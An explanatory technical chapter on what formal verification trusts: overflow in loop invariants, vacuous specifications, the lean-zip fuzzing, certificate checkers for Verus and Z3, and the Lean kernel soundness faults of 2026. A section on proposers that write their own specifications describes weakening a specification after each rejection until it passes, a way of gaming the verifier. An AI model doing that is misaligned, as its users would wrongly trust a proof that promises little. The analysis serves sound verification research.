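*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that builds the error bounds into the training. It passes whole sets of states through the network and calculates a range guaranteed to contain every output. For example, if B = x² − 2 and x is between −1 and 1, then x² is between 0 and 1, so B is between −2 and −1. The upper end is below 0, which proves that the initial condition holds for all these states at once.

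The method calculates the training penalty from these ranges. To cover the border, it repeatedly splits the region into smaller pieces and discards those where B cannot be 0. A penalty of zero proves all three conditions, so no separate solver is needed. The network's weights remain outside the trusted base, but the range calculation replaces the solver in it. If a range left out a possible output, a penalty of zero would no longer be a proof.

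Kranzlmüller and colleagues compared their method with FOSSIL on 13 systems, with ten runs each. The table gives average times for six of the systems. Their method succeeded in every run.

| System | Variables | Set-based training | FOSSIL | FOSSIL's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 2 | 19.0 s | 0.1 s | 100% |
| Lyapunov | 3 | 2.1 s | 0.5 s | 100% |
| Peruffo (4D) | 4 | 0.5 s | 9.9 s | 100% |
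| Peruffo (6D) | 6 | 3.1 s | 12.2 s | 70% |
| Peruffo (8D) | 8 | 1.0 s | 47.7 s | 80% |
| Ratschan (9D) | 9 | 1.1 s | 1.6 s | 100% |

FOSSIL was faster on four of the 13 systems, although the paper describes it as consistently slower. The perfect success rate depended on choosing a suitable network for each system. On the Exponential system, for instance, a network with a single linear layer never produced a barrier function within 10,000 rounds of training.

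Other work improves the check without changing the training. FOSSIL's method needs a smooth network because the border condition uses the slope of B, and a ReLU network has kinks where the slope is undefined. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for such networks. A check based on it can therefore prove either that a candidate is a barrier function or that it is not, whereas a dReal counterexample may only come close to violating the conditions.

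## A wrapping counter and a compression library: trust in the encoding and the specification

A proof from FOSSIL applies to a real aircraft only if the differential equation describes the aircraft correctly. Similarly, program verifiers prove theorems about an encoding of the program, but users want to know what the program will do on a machine. The theorem can be true and the claim about the running program false, either because the encoding differs from the machine or because the specification leaves out something the user cares about, and a better proposer would not fix either problem.

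### The running loop on 32 bits

In the running example, a loop starts x at 3 and adds 7 on each iteration, and the verifier accepted "x mod 7 = 3" as proof that x never equals 700. That proof treated x as an unbounded integer. Suppose the real program stores x as an unsigned 32-bit integer, which can hold values from 0 to 4,294,967,295 (2³² − 1). If an addition exceeds the maximum, the machine subtracts 2³² and x wraps around.

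After 613,566,756 rounds, x is 4,294,967,295, which still leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7. Adding 7 should give 4,294,967,302, but the machine stores 6. Since 2³² is not a multiple of 7, every wrap changes the remainder. The first seven passes through the range start at 3, 6, 2, 5, 1, 4 and 0, so the seventh runs through the multiples of 7. x reaches 700 after 3,681,400,639 rounds, because 3 + 7 × 3,681,400,639 = 6 × 2³² + 700. At a billion rounds per second, this takes less than four seconds.

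The theorem about unbounded integers is still true, but the program violates its specification. The proposed invariant was the best one available, and a mathematician who supplied it by hand would have got the same misleading proof.

If the verifier instead models 32-bit arithmetic exactly, it rejects the guess. The solver returns x = 4,294,967,295, which satisfies the candidate, but the next value is 6, which does not. This is the only counterexample to induction among the 613,566,757 values that satisfy the candidate, and the program reaches it, unlike 693 in the first section. No other guess would pass either. Because 7 is odd, x takes every 32-bit value before it returns to 3, so "x never equals k" is false for every k that fits in 32 bits.

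By contrast, the 32-bit counter that Wu and colleagues used to explain Lemur keeps its invariant when it wraps. The counter grows by 4, and its invariant, that x is a multiple of 4, survives because 4 divides 2³². Wrapping preserves remainders only for divisors of 2³², which are the powers of two up to 2³². For that program, the unbounded encoding would have led to the right answer by luck.

*Equational Bit-Vector Solving via Strong Gröbner Bases* (2024) gives a method for finding invariants that hold on wrapping integers. In one example, x starts at 1, y starts at 9, and both repeatedly increase by 1. The difference y − x is always 8 if the subtraction also wraps. Over unbounded integers, this would mean y is always greater than x, but on the machine y eventually wraps to 0 while x is 4,294,967,288.

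### Forbidding overflow

Exact machine arithmetic can slow a solver down considerably. *Verifying Device Drivers with Pancake* (2025), which covers drivers written in a small systems language, therefore encodes machine words as unbounded integers and forbids overflow. The proof also holds for machine words, because the two kinds of arithmetic agree as long as nothing overflows. The original driver relied on intentional overflow, but removing it took only a one-line change.

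For the running loop, forbidding overflow adds the condition that x + 7 is at most 4,294,967,295. The candidate "x mod 7 = 3" doesn't guarantee this, so the verifier rejects it. If the loop also stopped once x reached 1,000, x could never exceed 1,006, and the same candidate would pass.

Verus, a verifier for Rust, makes similar checks. In an example from *Curriculum proof repair with learned counterexamples*, a loop computes the cube of each number in a list. The function's precondition guarantees that every cube fits in 32 bits, but Verus rejects the loop until the invariant repeats that bound.

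Such checks have found overflows in programs that automated provers had already verified, as *Automated Verification of Integer Overflow* (2019) reports. *Automatic Repair of Overflowing Expressions with Abstract Interpretation* (2013) suggests that tools should also propose repairs that keep an expression's mathematical value but avoid the overflow, such as using a wider integer. With 64 bits, the running loop would still reach 700, but only after about 400 years at a billion rounds per second.

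Termination proofs have the same weakness. Take a loop that adds 1 to y while y ≤ n. Over unbounded integers, max(n − y + 1, 0) is a valid ranking function, so it would pass under νTerm's encoding. But if n is the largest Java integer, every y satisfies the test and the loop never ends.

The verifier's arithmetic can wrap too. *2LS for Program Analysis* (2023) considers a signed 8-bit x that increases by 1 each round and wraps from 127 to −128. The measure −x falls by 1 each round except when x wraps, when it rises by 255. If the verifier calculated the change in 8 bits, the rise of 255 would appear as a fall of 1, and the verifier would wrongly accept the measure. 2LS avoids this by calculating with enough extra bits.

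### Memory, other threads and the physical world

An encoding may also treat every variable as separate. If a pointer elsewhere in the program refers to x, a statement that writes 700 through the pointer changes x without naming it. Another thread could also change x between two rounds of the loop, and a step condition that covers only the loop's own code would not account for that change. Some models exclude multithreaded programs. Slides from June by Lean (2026) describe a model of x64 processors intended only for sequential software.

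The same slides mention differential privacy, which adds random noise to published statistics to protect the people in the data. Mironov's attack broke this protection by exploiting floating-point arithmetic, which only approximates the real numbers.

For physical systems, the encoding includes measured quantities. The barrier function x² − 2 proved that a system with dx/dt = −x, starting between −1 and 1, never reaches |x| ≥ 2. Suppose the engineers left out a steady wind, which changes the equation to dx/dt = c − x. At the border x = √2, the barrier function then changes at rate 2√2c − 4, so it still works for values of c between 0 and about 1.41. With c = 3, x drifts towards 3 and enters the unsafe set. Engineers who are unsure of c can use the solver to check the conditions for a range of values.

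### What the theorem about lean-zip covers

Lean is a programming language and proof assistant in which people write theorems and proofs that a small program checks. Early in 2026, language-model agents rewrote zlib, a widely used C compression library, in Lean. The result, lean-zip, passed zlib's existing tests. De Moura (2026) reports in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* that the agents worked with minimal human guidance and also proved the main theorem, that decompressing compressed data returns the original for any data smaller than one gigabyte and at every compression level.

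The size limit was a by-product of how the agents built the proof. In the version shown on Lean's June slides, the caller sets a maximum output size and the theorem covers any data within that limit.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, an April post by the blogger kirancodes, describes an attempt to break lean-zip. He removed the theorems, the documentation and the links to the C library so that the Claude agent testing the code would not learn it had been verified. The agent used fuzzing, which runs a program on many altered inputs and watches for crashes. Sixteen fuzzers ran the code 105,823,818 times over about 19 hours, and the agent also wrote 48 files modelled on known attacks on zlib.

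The tests found two faults. One was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives, which no theorem covered. A ZIP file's header gives the size of the compressed data, and lean-zip tried to reserve that much memory without checking it against the file's actual size. A 156-byte file whose header gave a size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash. Anyone who can submit a file to a service that uses this code can therefore shut the service down.

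The other fault was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that runs with every compiled Lean program. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + n bytes of memory. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest 64-bit value, the sum wraps round to 23, as the counter did in the earlier example. The runtime then reserved only 23 bytes but let the program read up to n bytes into them, overwriting whatever came next in memory. A crafted ZIP file could also trigger this fault. The runtime is part of the trusted base. The proofs assume that it handles arrays correctly, so they could not reveal the fault.

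Lean (2026) fixed the overflow in version 4.29.1, released on 14 April. The runtime now checks the sum and reports that memory has run out if it overflows. The theorem about compression was already true and needed no change, even though the verified library could corrupt memory until the repair.

The theorem is also narrower than "proved correct" suggests. It covers only data that lean-zip's own compressor produced, whereas an attacker can send anything. It would even hold for a library whose compressor and decompressor both returned their input unchanged, though the zlib tests would expose such a library.

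Even so, the proofs seem to have been worthwhile. kirancodes found no memory faults in the application code itself. *zlib security audit by 7asecurity* (James, February 2026) summarizes an audit of the C version of zlib whose findings included a heap buffer overflow and an infinite loop. The two examinations used different methods, so their counts are not comparable.

### Specifications that demand nothing

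A specification is vacuous if every program satisfies it. Here is a contract for a function that should return the larger of two numbers, with the precondition on the first line and the postcondition on the second:

```
requires  a < b and b < a
ensures   result = max(a, b)
```

No two numbers satisfy the precondition on the first line, so the postcondition on the second never has to hold. A sound verifier therefore accepts any function body, even one that always returns 0. A postcondition such as "result = result" constrains the function just as little, whatever the precondition.

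A false precondition, like the invariant "false", fails when the verifier checks it at the start. The verifier checks a precondition at each call from verified code, so if nothing calls the function, the contract passes.

Language models often leave out the postcondition. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 solve 164 programming tasks ten times each in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those had no postcondition. For these, Dafny still checked properties such as termination, but not whether the results were correct. The prompt came from an earlier study and included an example without a postcondition, which the model may have copied. Most of the programs did work, and 92.6% passed the basic tests, but the verifier's acceptance was not evidence of that.

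When models write specifications, weak ones are much more common than vacuous ones. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 7,081 programs with model-written contracts that Verus had accepted. Only 104 had a false precondition or an always-true postcondition, but 1,672 failed at least one test of the contract against specific inputs and outputs. In one example, a function should return the shortest list in a collection. The contract required the right length but not that the list come from the collection, so for the lists [1, 2] and [3] it would allow the answer [9].

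Other studies also found weak specifications. *Re:Form* (2025) classified 60 failures as weak specifications and only 4 as trivial ones. In *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), a model had to specify pairs of numbers with no common factor above 1. Its specification required only that the two numbers not both be even, which allows 3 and 6 even though they share the factor 3.

### Reviewing and testing specifications

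A common reply is that specifications are shorter than programs, so people can check them. De Moura argues that writing a specification is easier than writing an optimized program, and that a slow but obviously correct program can serve as the specification. The verifier then only has to prove that the optimized program gives the same results.

ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) presents a Zstandard decompressor written in Lean, including a function that builds decoding tables. The format's standard supplies three sample tables for testing. Language models took about 20 minutes to prove four properties of every table the function can produce, including that the table has the right size. A reviewer has to understand the theorem's statement, about ten lines plus the definitions it uses, but doesn't have to read the proof.

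Tests can help with the review. Dafny's verifier, for example, uses only a function's contract when it checks code that calls the function. If a test calls the function on 3 and 5 and asserts that the result is 5, the assertion fails unless the contract implies it. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), such assertions exposed weak or missing postconditions in code that had already passed verification.

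But a finite set of tests can miss a weak specification, just as it can miss a faulty program. Wang and colleagues deliberately weakened the postconditions of 415 contracts, and their tests caught 334. Of the 4,749 accepted programs that passed every available test, Verus could prove the contract equivalent to the reference contract for only 63.2%. The true share may be higher, because contracts can be equivalent even when Verus fails to prove it. Reviewers also examined 61 reference contracts that had looked suspicious and judged 36 of them possibly defective.

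Reviewers can also approve a correct specification without noticing what it omits. The main theorem of lean-zip is correct but does not cover the archive reader. De Moura gives the example of a cryptographic library that returns correct results but takes slightly longer for some secret keys than for others, which can reveal the key. A specification that covers only the results cannot rule this out. Proving that it does not happen requires an encoding that includes timing.

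### When the proposer also writes the specification

The central claim assumes that the specification is fixed before the proposer guesses an invariant. If the proposer also chooses the specification, acceptance still proves that the program, as encoded, meets it. But whether that specification is the one the user wanted then depends on the proposer's accuracy and honesty, neither of which the central claim relies on.

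Repeated attempts are harmless against a fixed specification, but they become a risk when the proposer can weaken the specification after each rejection until something passes. A high acceptance rate may therefore mean only that a system writes weak specifications. Wang and colleagues compared two systems that used GPT-4o, and the one with the higher acceptance rate (77.0% against 73.4%) also wrote many more postconditions that were always true. Higher acceptance did not reliably come with better contracts across the other systems and models either.

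A proposer can still safely write contracts for functions inside a program, as Houdini does, because the verifier checks each one against the function's body and its callers. If a postcondition is too weak, the caller's proof fails. The outermost specification has no caller to check it against, so someone other than the proposer has to decide whether it is the right one.

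## Verus and Z3: trust in the condition generator and the solver

Even with the right specification and an exact encoding, the verdict on a guessed invariant also depends on the verification-condition generator and the solver. A fault in either can let a false claim pass, however good the guess is. To guard against this, some projects prove a generator correct once, while others check the output of the generator and the solver on every run.

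### Proof-carrying code

An operating system can run an application's code faster if it loads the code into its own kernel, but a faulty or hostile program can do great damage there. Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), proposed that whoever supplies the code should send a proof of its safety along with it:

1. The receiver publishes a safety policy, which consists of rules for what the code may do, a precondition and a postcondition.
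2. The sender supplies the machine code, an invariant for every loop, and a proof.
3. The receiver computes the verification condition from the code, the invariants and its own policy.
4. The receiver checks that the proof is a proof of that condition. If it is, the code can run without further safety checks.

Necula's main example is a hand-optimized assembly routine that adds up the numbers in a list. Its loop invariant is that one register holds a list and another holds an integer.

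Step 3 protects the receiver. If the sender also supplied the verification condition, it could send "0 = 0" with a valid proof, whatever the code did. Because the receiver computes the condition, an invariant that fails the step condition leads to a formula that has no proof. Necula points out that if someone alters the code or the proof in transit, either the check fails or the altered code is also safe.

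The sender can use any compiler, any theorem prover and any source of invariants, since none is in the trusted base. The receiver trusts its policy, its condition generator and its proof checker. Necula kept the checker small by encoding proofs in a simple logical language, where checking a proof means checking types. A naive version of that type checker takes a couple of pages of code.

Necula and Schneck (2003), in *A Sound Framework for Untrusted Verification-Condition Generators*, then moved most of the generator out of the trusted base. In their design, the sender also supplies most of the verifier, which must follow a fixed protocol when it interacts with a small trusted part. They proved the design sound and gave preliminary evidence that the untrusted part could handle loop invariants and indirect jumps, whose targets the program computes as it runs.

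### One function on its way through Verus

Many verifiers in use today, including Verus, do not ask for such a proof. Verus accepts a Rust function if Z3 answers "unsatisfiable" to every query about it. Here is a version of the running loop with Verus's annotations. It adds 7 to x until x reaches a limit of at most 1,000, and then returns x:

```
fn climb(limit: u32) -> (r: u32)
    requires limit <= 1000
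    ensures r != 700
{
    let mut x: u32 = 3;
    while x < limit
        invariant x % 7 == 3, limit <= 1000
        decreases 1006 - x
    {
        x = x + 7;
    }
    x
}
```

The invariant includes the bound on the limit so that Verus can rule out overflow, and the "decreases" line supplies a ranking function. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) describes the stages through which Verus turns such a function into queries. VIR and AIR are Verus's two intermediate languages, and SMT-LIB is the standard text format for solvers. The faults in the last column are invented.

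| Stage | What it does | A fault that would let a false claim pass |
|---|---|---|
| Rust to VIR | translates the code and its annotations, starting from the Rust compiler's own representation | leaves out the overflow check for x + 7 |
| VIR to AIR | produces simple statements and assertions, without the loop | tests the loop body only from x = 3 |
| AIR to SMT-LIB | forms the verification condition and prints it as text | uses one name for the old and the new value of x |
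| Z3 | looks for values that violate the condition | answers "unsatisfiable" although such values exist |

Suppose the specification is that the function never returns 703, which is false because it returns 703 when the limit is 700. The candidate "x ≤ 10" should fail the step condition, because the loop takes x from 10 to 17. To test that condition, the generator has to let x take any value that satisfies both the candidate and the loop's test. If it kept x at its initial value of 3, it would check only the round from 3 to 10, and the candidate would pass because 10 satisfies it. The false specification would then pass too, because "x ≤ 10" rules out 703.

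The next stage gives each new value of a variable its own name. In simplified form, the query for the step condition of the original candidate looks like this, where x0 is the value before the round and x1 the value after it:

```
(assert (= (mod x0 7) 3))
(assert (<= limit 1000))
(assert (< x0 limit))
(assert (= x1 (+ x0 7)))
(assert (not (= (mod x1 7) 3)))
(check-sat)
```

If the generator printed x0 in place of x1, the fourth line would require x0 to equal x0 + 7. No integer satisfies this, so Z3 would correctly return "unsatisfiable" for any candidate. In both cases, "x ≤ 10" passes because the query is wrong, even though the solver answers it correctly.

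The solver can also be wrong. When it returns "satisfiable", it can also return the values it found, which anyone can check by substituting them into the formula. For the candidate "x ≤ 10", it might return x0 = 10 and x1 = 17. If the values don't satisfy the formula, the error is obvious. When it returns only "unsatisfiable", the result covers infinitely many integers and includes no values to check, so a wrong result looks the same as a right one. A wrong "unsatisfiable" is also more serious, because it can make the verifier accept a false claim, whereas a wrong "satisfiable" can make it fail to prove a true one.

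### Generators with a soundness proof

Proving the generator sound can rule out the first kind of error for every program. Dafny's own verifier has no such proof, and testers have found soundness bugs in it. In *Verified VCG and Verified Compiler for Dafny*, Nezamabadi, Myreen and Tan (2025) built a generator for a subset of Dafny that includes while loops, arrays and mutually recursive methods, and proved it sound in the HOL4 proof assistant.

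They first defined what each statement does when it runs, then gave rules that work backwards from a desired result to a condition that guarantees it. According to the soundness theorem, if each method's precondition implies the condition computed for its body, every method that starts in a state satisfying its precondition terminates without a run-time error and satisfies its postcondition. A second theorem shows that the generator produces only conditions that follow from the rules.

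The theorems do not cover the untrusted front end, which turns the source text into the form that the generator reads. They also do not cover solving the conditions automatically. The generator is not connected to an SMT solver yet, so Nezamabadi and colleagues proved the conditions by hand, and only for two methods. These were a method that swaps two elements of an array and McCarthy's 91 function, a recursive function that returns 91 for every integer n up to 100 and n − 10 for larger n. They compiled the 91 function with a compiler that they had proved correct, so the result also applies to the compiled function.

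Their definition of the language differs from Dafny's in one way that could matter. It fills a new array with a default value, whereas Dafny's reference manual allows the array to contain arbitrary values. A program that relies on the default could therefore pass this generator. The program would behave as proved with their compiler, which follows the same definition, but might not with another Dafny compiler.

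*Formalization of a Realistic Verification-Condition Generator for an Intermediate Verification Language* (Gladshtein and Leino, 2026) proves a similar result for B3, a new intermediate language, like VIR and AIR in Verus. It shows that if every condition B3's generator produces is valid, the B3 program meets its specification. The translations into B3 and from B3 to SMT-LIB remain unverified.

The soundness proof uses two definitions of what a loop does. The first unrolls the loop round by round and is easy to recognize as correct. The second requires a set of states that contains the starting state and that the loop body preserves. Such a set is an inductive invariant, and this definition is much closer to what the generator tests. The proof shows that the generator is sound for the second definition and then that the first follows from the second. Because the proof must also cover infinite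 runs, it can't simply be an induction on the number of rounds.

Gladshtein and Leino wrote and checked this proof in Dafny, whose verifier relies on an older, unverified condition generator and an SMT solver. The theorem therefore depends on the kind of tools it is about. Proofs in HOL4 or the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL avoid that dependence. Wildmoser, Nipkow, Klein and Nanz used Isabelle/HOL for an earlier verified generator in *Prototyping Proof Carrying Code*.

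### Wrong answers from Z3 and cvc5

Even if the condition generator is verified, the solver must still be trusted. Sun, Yang and Zhou (2025), in *Once4All*, tested Z3 and cvc5, another widely used solver, with about ten million formulas. They used GPT-4 to write programs that generate pieces of formulas, including pieces for recently added solver features, and inserted the pieces into formulas that had triggered bugs before. If two solvers gave opposite answers, they evaluated the formula on the values supplied by the solver that had answered "satisfiable". If the values satisfied the formula, the other solver was wrong.

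Sun and colleagues reported 45 solver bugs, of which the developers confirmed 43 and fixed 40. Most of the bugs (35) were crashes, which cannot make a careful verifier accept a claim. In six cases a solver correctly returned "satisfiable" but gave values that did not satisfy the formula. The remaining four were soundness bugs, three in Z3 and one in cvc5. Sun and colleagues use that term for both a wrong "satisfiable" and a wrong "unsatisfiable", so the count does not show how many of the four could have made a false claim pass. Most of the confirmed bugs existed only in development versions of the solvers, but three in Z3 had gone unnoticed for more than six years.

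TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* describes how cvc5 wrongly returned "unsatisfiable" when checking whether 2a + b can equal 4 modulo a very large prime. A solution exists, for example a = 0 and b = 4. But one of cvc5's procedures handles sums that represent binary numbers, and it treated 2a + b as a two-bit number. Because two bits can represent at most 3, the procedure reported that no solution existed. It had not checked that a and b were bits, although the code for that check came a few lines later. TBTL found the bug while testing its own verifier, which relies on cvc5, and fixed it by moving six lines. The cvc5 developers merged the fix on 27 February 2026.

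Philipp reports wrong "unsatisfiable" answers from several solvers, including Z3 in its default configuration. One formula requires that a set B contain 0, that all its elements be numbers from 0 to 3, and that the union of B with itself have four elements. The set {0, 1, 2, 3} satisfies the formula, but Z3 returns "unsatisfiable". Z3 also returns wrong answers about integer division under certain non-default options. Philipp reported the defects on 18 November 2026, and within three days Z3's maintainers had closed his three reports, two of them with a fix.

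None of these Z3 errors can affect Verus, because Verus never sends Z3 queries about finite sets and never turns on those options. But people found these errors by testing formulas that triggered them, and Z3 has had dozens of soundness bugs. Nobody can tell from an "unsatisfiable" result alone whether another bug caused it.

### A certificate for "unsatisfiable"

A solver can support an "unsatisfiable" answer with a certificate, a list of reasoning steps that a much simpler program can check. Philipp gives an example with two variables, here called p and q, each of which is either true or false. The formula consists of four clauses, all of which have to be true:

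1. p or q
2. p or not q
3. not p or q
4. not p or not q

The certificate adds two more clauses and names the earlier clauses that justify each of them:

5. p, from clauses 1 and 2. Suppose p is false. Clause 1 then requires q to be true, which makes clause 2 false.
6. A contradiction, from clauses 5, 3 and 4. Clause 5 requires p to be true, and clause 3 then requires q to be true, which makes clause 4 false.

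The checker follows the named clauses in order and confirms that the last one comes out false, without searching for anything. It could also have tried all four combinations of values for such a small formula, but a formula with 300 variables has more combinations than any computer could try.

If we delete clause 4, the formula becomes satisfiable with both variables true. The certificate then fails at step 6, since no remaining clause is false. A sound checker would reject any other certificate too, so it would never accept a solver's wrong answer of "unsatisfiable", just as a sound verifier never accepts a wrong invariant.

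This argument requires trusting the checker instead, and checkers also have bugs. For example, the checker lrat-check accepts a final step that names no clauses, and Philipp used this to make it accept a false proof that a satisfiable formula was unsatisfiable.

The checker must also check the proof against the right formula. Sundance, a new solver that produces proofs, ignores commands that withdraw an earlier requirement. If a script requires x = 1, withdraws this, and then requires x = 2, Sundance returns "unsatisfiable" with a valid proof that x cannot equal both 1 and 2. To catch such errors, the checker must read the original script, much as Necula's receiver computes the verification condition itself.

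Verus's queries contain integers and quantifiers as well as true-or-false variables, so their certificates need more kinds of steps. For linear inequalities, the certificate lists a multiplier for each inequality. Suppose a query requires y ≥ 7, y ≤ 2x and x ≤ 3. With multipliers 1, 1 and 2, the inequalities add up to 7 ≤ 6, which is false. Finding suitable multipliers can take a long search, but the checker only has to multiply and add. If Z3 cannot yet justify a step, it marks the step as a hole, and the checkers reject it.

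### Two checkers and a suspicious circle

Z3 did not produce such certificates in a form that Philipp could use, so he had AI agents, mostly Claude Opus 5.5, extend it. The agents also wrote the checkers and proved them sound. A human decided what to build and reviewed the specifications, which were about 5,100 lines. Nobody reviewed the generated code or proofs, which came to 44,653 lines of Isabelle and 87,245 lines of Rust.

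Philipp used two checkers for these certificates. The agents wrote the first in Isabelle/HOL, where they defined what it means for a query to be satisfiable, wrote the checking rules, and proved that the checker accepts a certificate only if the query is unsatisfiable. Isabelle then generated an executable program from the definitions. The second checker is a faster Rust program, which the agents verified with Verus against a line-by-line copy of the Isabelle definitions. A query normally counts as certified only if both checkers accept its certificate. Queries about the bits of machine words go to a separate system with only one checker.

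Trusting the Rust checker looks circular because its correctness rests on Verus, which relies on Z3, the program whose answers the checker is supposed to check. Philipp's agents certified every answer that Z3 gave while Verus was verifying the checkers, but a faulty checker might accept false certificates about itself. The Isabelle checker solves this problem because it does not rely on Verus or Z3, and a false certificate would have to pass it too.

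The checkers are not fully independent. The agents who wrote the Rust version had read the Isabelle definitions, and all the agents used models from one family, which may tend to make the same mistakes. This matters less for the soundness proofs, which different programs check, than for the specifications and the unverified code that reads the input.

### Checking the last translation

A certificate shows that the formula sent to Z3 is unsatisfiable, but not that the formula correctly encodes the verification condition. If Verus had mistakenly printed "x0 = x0 + 7", which is never true, the certificate would still be valid. Philipp's agents therefore also checked the last translation, from AIR to SMT-LIB.

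An Isabelle formalization defines what each AIR statement does and includes a proof that a valid verification condition rules out any execution that reaches a failing assertion. A validator then reads Verus's record of the AIR code, recomputes the condition and compares it with the text that Verus sent to Z3, allowing for consistent renaming of variables. If the comparison succeeds, the two checkers certify exactly the text that the validator approved. This approach, called translation validation, checks each run of a translator instead of proving the translator correct for all inputs.

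The weak point was the definition of AIR. Agents that had not written it reviewed it six times and found faults in four of the six rounds. The validator reported complete success throughout. In the fourth round, a reviewer constructed a name that the validator and one of the checkers split into symbols differently, which produced a spurious query that the system reported as both validated and certified. After the repair, the validator and the checker agreed on how to read a million random inputs and a million altered ones.

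Philipp regards this episode as the strongest evidence for the design, because the independent review found what the authors' own tests had missed. It also suggests that a formal definition can look right and pass every automatic test while allowing a false proof. The reviewers used the same family of models as the authors, so later reviews that found nothing provide only limited evidence that no faults remain.

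### 3,726 queries

The system certified and validated all 3,726 queries that Verus produced for 20 Rust packages (crates). Both checkers accepted 3,710 of them, and the system for machine words handled the other 16. Philipp measured the times on one laptop that was also doing other work. One of the crates, which the agents built in the same project, is a checker for answer-set programs, a different kind of logic program.

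| Crate | Queries | Verus | Certification and validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker for answer-set programs | 1,944 | 75.0 s | 544.9 s |
| Checker for Verus's queries | 1,394 | 1,290.9 s | 743.2 s |
| Checker for true-or-false formulas | 195 | 17.7 s | 31.6 s |
| 17 example crates | 193 | 21.1 s | 25.6 s |
| Total | 3,726 | 1,404.7 s | 1,345.3 s |

Overall, the checking took about as long as Verus itself, largely because Verus was unusually slow on one crate. For the other 19 crates together, Verus took 114 seconds and the checking took 602, more than five times as long. That is still fast enough for a check that somebody might run once before a release.

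The perfect coverage is harder to generalize because all the crates came from the project or its only author. Nine are from his Verus tutorial, an agent wrote eight to explore Verus's features, and three are the checkers themselves. Philipp acknowledges that the result shows only that the certificates cover the code they were built for. Queries about strings, for example, would come back as not certified.

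### What remains trusted

The table lists the components that matter for Verus's queries.

| Component | Still trusted? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Z3, for certified queries | no | the checkers test its certificates |
| Verus's translation from AIR to SMT-LIB | no | the validator recomputes the condition |
| Most of the agents' code, and all their tests and reports | no | acceptance does not depend on them |
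| Verus's translation from Rust to AIR | yes | nothing checks it |
| Verus's standard library | yes | Z3 checked its proofs, and certificates cover only 95.9% of them |
| Code that reads the input or prints the verdict | yes | much of it has tests but no proof |
| Specifications, including the copy for Verus | yes | people and agents can only review and test them |
| Tools that stop agents from changing the specifications | yes | they are ordinary programs |
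| Isabelle's kernel and code generator, and the compilers | yes | everything else depends on them |

The translation from Rust to AIR is the largest gap for someone who uses Verus on their own code. Philipp knows of three bugs in the Verus version he used that let it verify a false statement without any suspicious annotation. In one, Verus treats two different bit-shift expressions as equal. The resulting query is unsatisfiable, Z3 correctly reports that, and the system certifies and validates the result. Philipp says the checkers use none of the affected features.

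To look for further faults in the generator, Philipp's agents made 500 small random changes to verified code, of which 492 still compiled. Verus rejected 396 of these. The agents examined the other 96 and found none that pointed to a fault in the generator. Many were harmless or changed something the specification did not cover. But changing the program mainly tests whether its specification is strong enough, and tests the translation only indirectly.

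The code that prints the verdict must also be correct. At one stage, Verus accepted a checker that had been deliberately altered to print "verified" for every certificate it rejected, because the proof covered the checker's decision but not the message it printed. Philipp's agents then extended the proof up to the call to the printing code. The few lines that do the printing are still trusted without proof.

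The code that reads queries about machine words is another weak spot because there is no second version to compare it with. When a reviewer deliberately introduced 18 errors into it, the agents' original tests missed 15. Three of the missed errors could have let a false claim pass, including one that confused "greater than" with "greater than or equal to". The agents added 101 tests, which catch all 18 errors.

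The validation theorem also assumes that the general facts Verus adds to each query, such as facts about the types a program uses, are consistent. If they contradicted one another, every query would be unsatisfiable and the theorem would guarantee nothing, like the contract with the impossible precondition. The link between this theorem and the theorem about the checkers also rests partly on argument and testing instead of a machine-checked proof.

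All the Isabelle proofs depend on Isabelle's kernel, the program that checks each of their steps. The kernel is much smaller than Z3, but a fault in it could still let a false theorem through.

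## The Lean kernel faults of July 2026: guesses against an imperfect checker

In a proof assistant such as Isabelle or Lean, only the kernel decides whether a proof is correct. Search procedures, plug-ins and language models propose proofs, so they are outside the trusted base, like the proposer of an invariant. Lean turns each proposal into a proof term, an expression that spells out every step for the kernel to check.

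Someone could state in Lean that x never equals 700 in the running loop, and a language model could submit a proof by induction using the invariant "x mod 7 = 3". If the kernel is sound, no submission can prove the false claim that x never equals 703, but in July 2026 Lean's kernel turned out to be unsound.

### Two faults in one week

Lean 4.32.1, released on 22 July, fixed the first fault (Lean, 2026). Patrick Hulin had found it with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model from OpenAI. The kernel was missing a check on one kind of definition, so a malicious program could make it accept a proof of "False", from which any statement can be proved.

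The first fault did little practical harm. The malicious program had to run in the same process as the kernel, where it already had cruder ways to get a bad proof accepted. The fault did not affect people who used comparator, Lean's recommended tool for checking proofs from untrusted sources, because comparator runs the kernel where such programs cannot reach it.

The second fault was more serious. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, and Lean's kernel accepted it. Lawrence Paulson, Isabelle's original developer, explains the conjecture in his Machine Logic post *Why is it all in the kernel?* Nearly a century ago, Collatz conjectured that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and otherwise triple it and add 1. Starting from 3, for example, gives 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

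In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the forum user skybrian quotes the developers' account of what happened next. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's disproof to a short proof of "False" and reported it. The developers had a fix within an hour and released it the same day in version 4.32.2 (Lean, 2026). When simplifying certain nested data types, the kernel had been dropping some expressions without checking them. The conjecture is still open, and the same fault could also have produced a "proof" that it is true.

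Comparator did not protect its users this time, because it runs the kernel that had the fault. Kumar's disproof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, a separate checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. That version made the check that Lean's kernel had left out but lacked a different one, and the disproof exploited both gaps. Jeremy Chen had independently reported nanoda's fault, and nanoda had a fix a week before Gopinathan's report. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix to Lean, suggested that models strong enough to find such faults had just become available.

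### How often people find kernel faults

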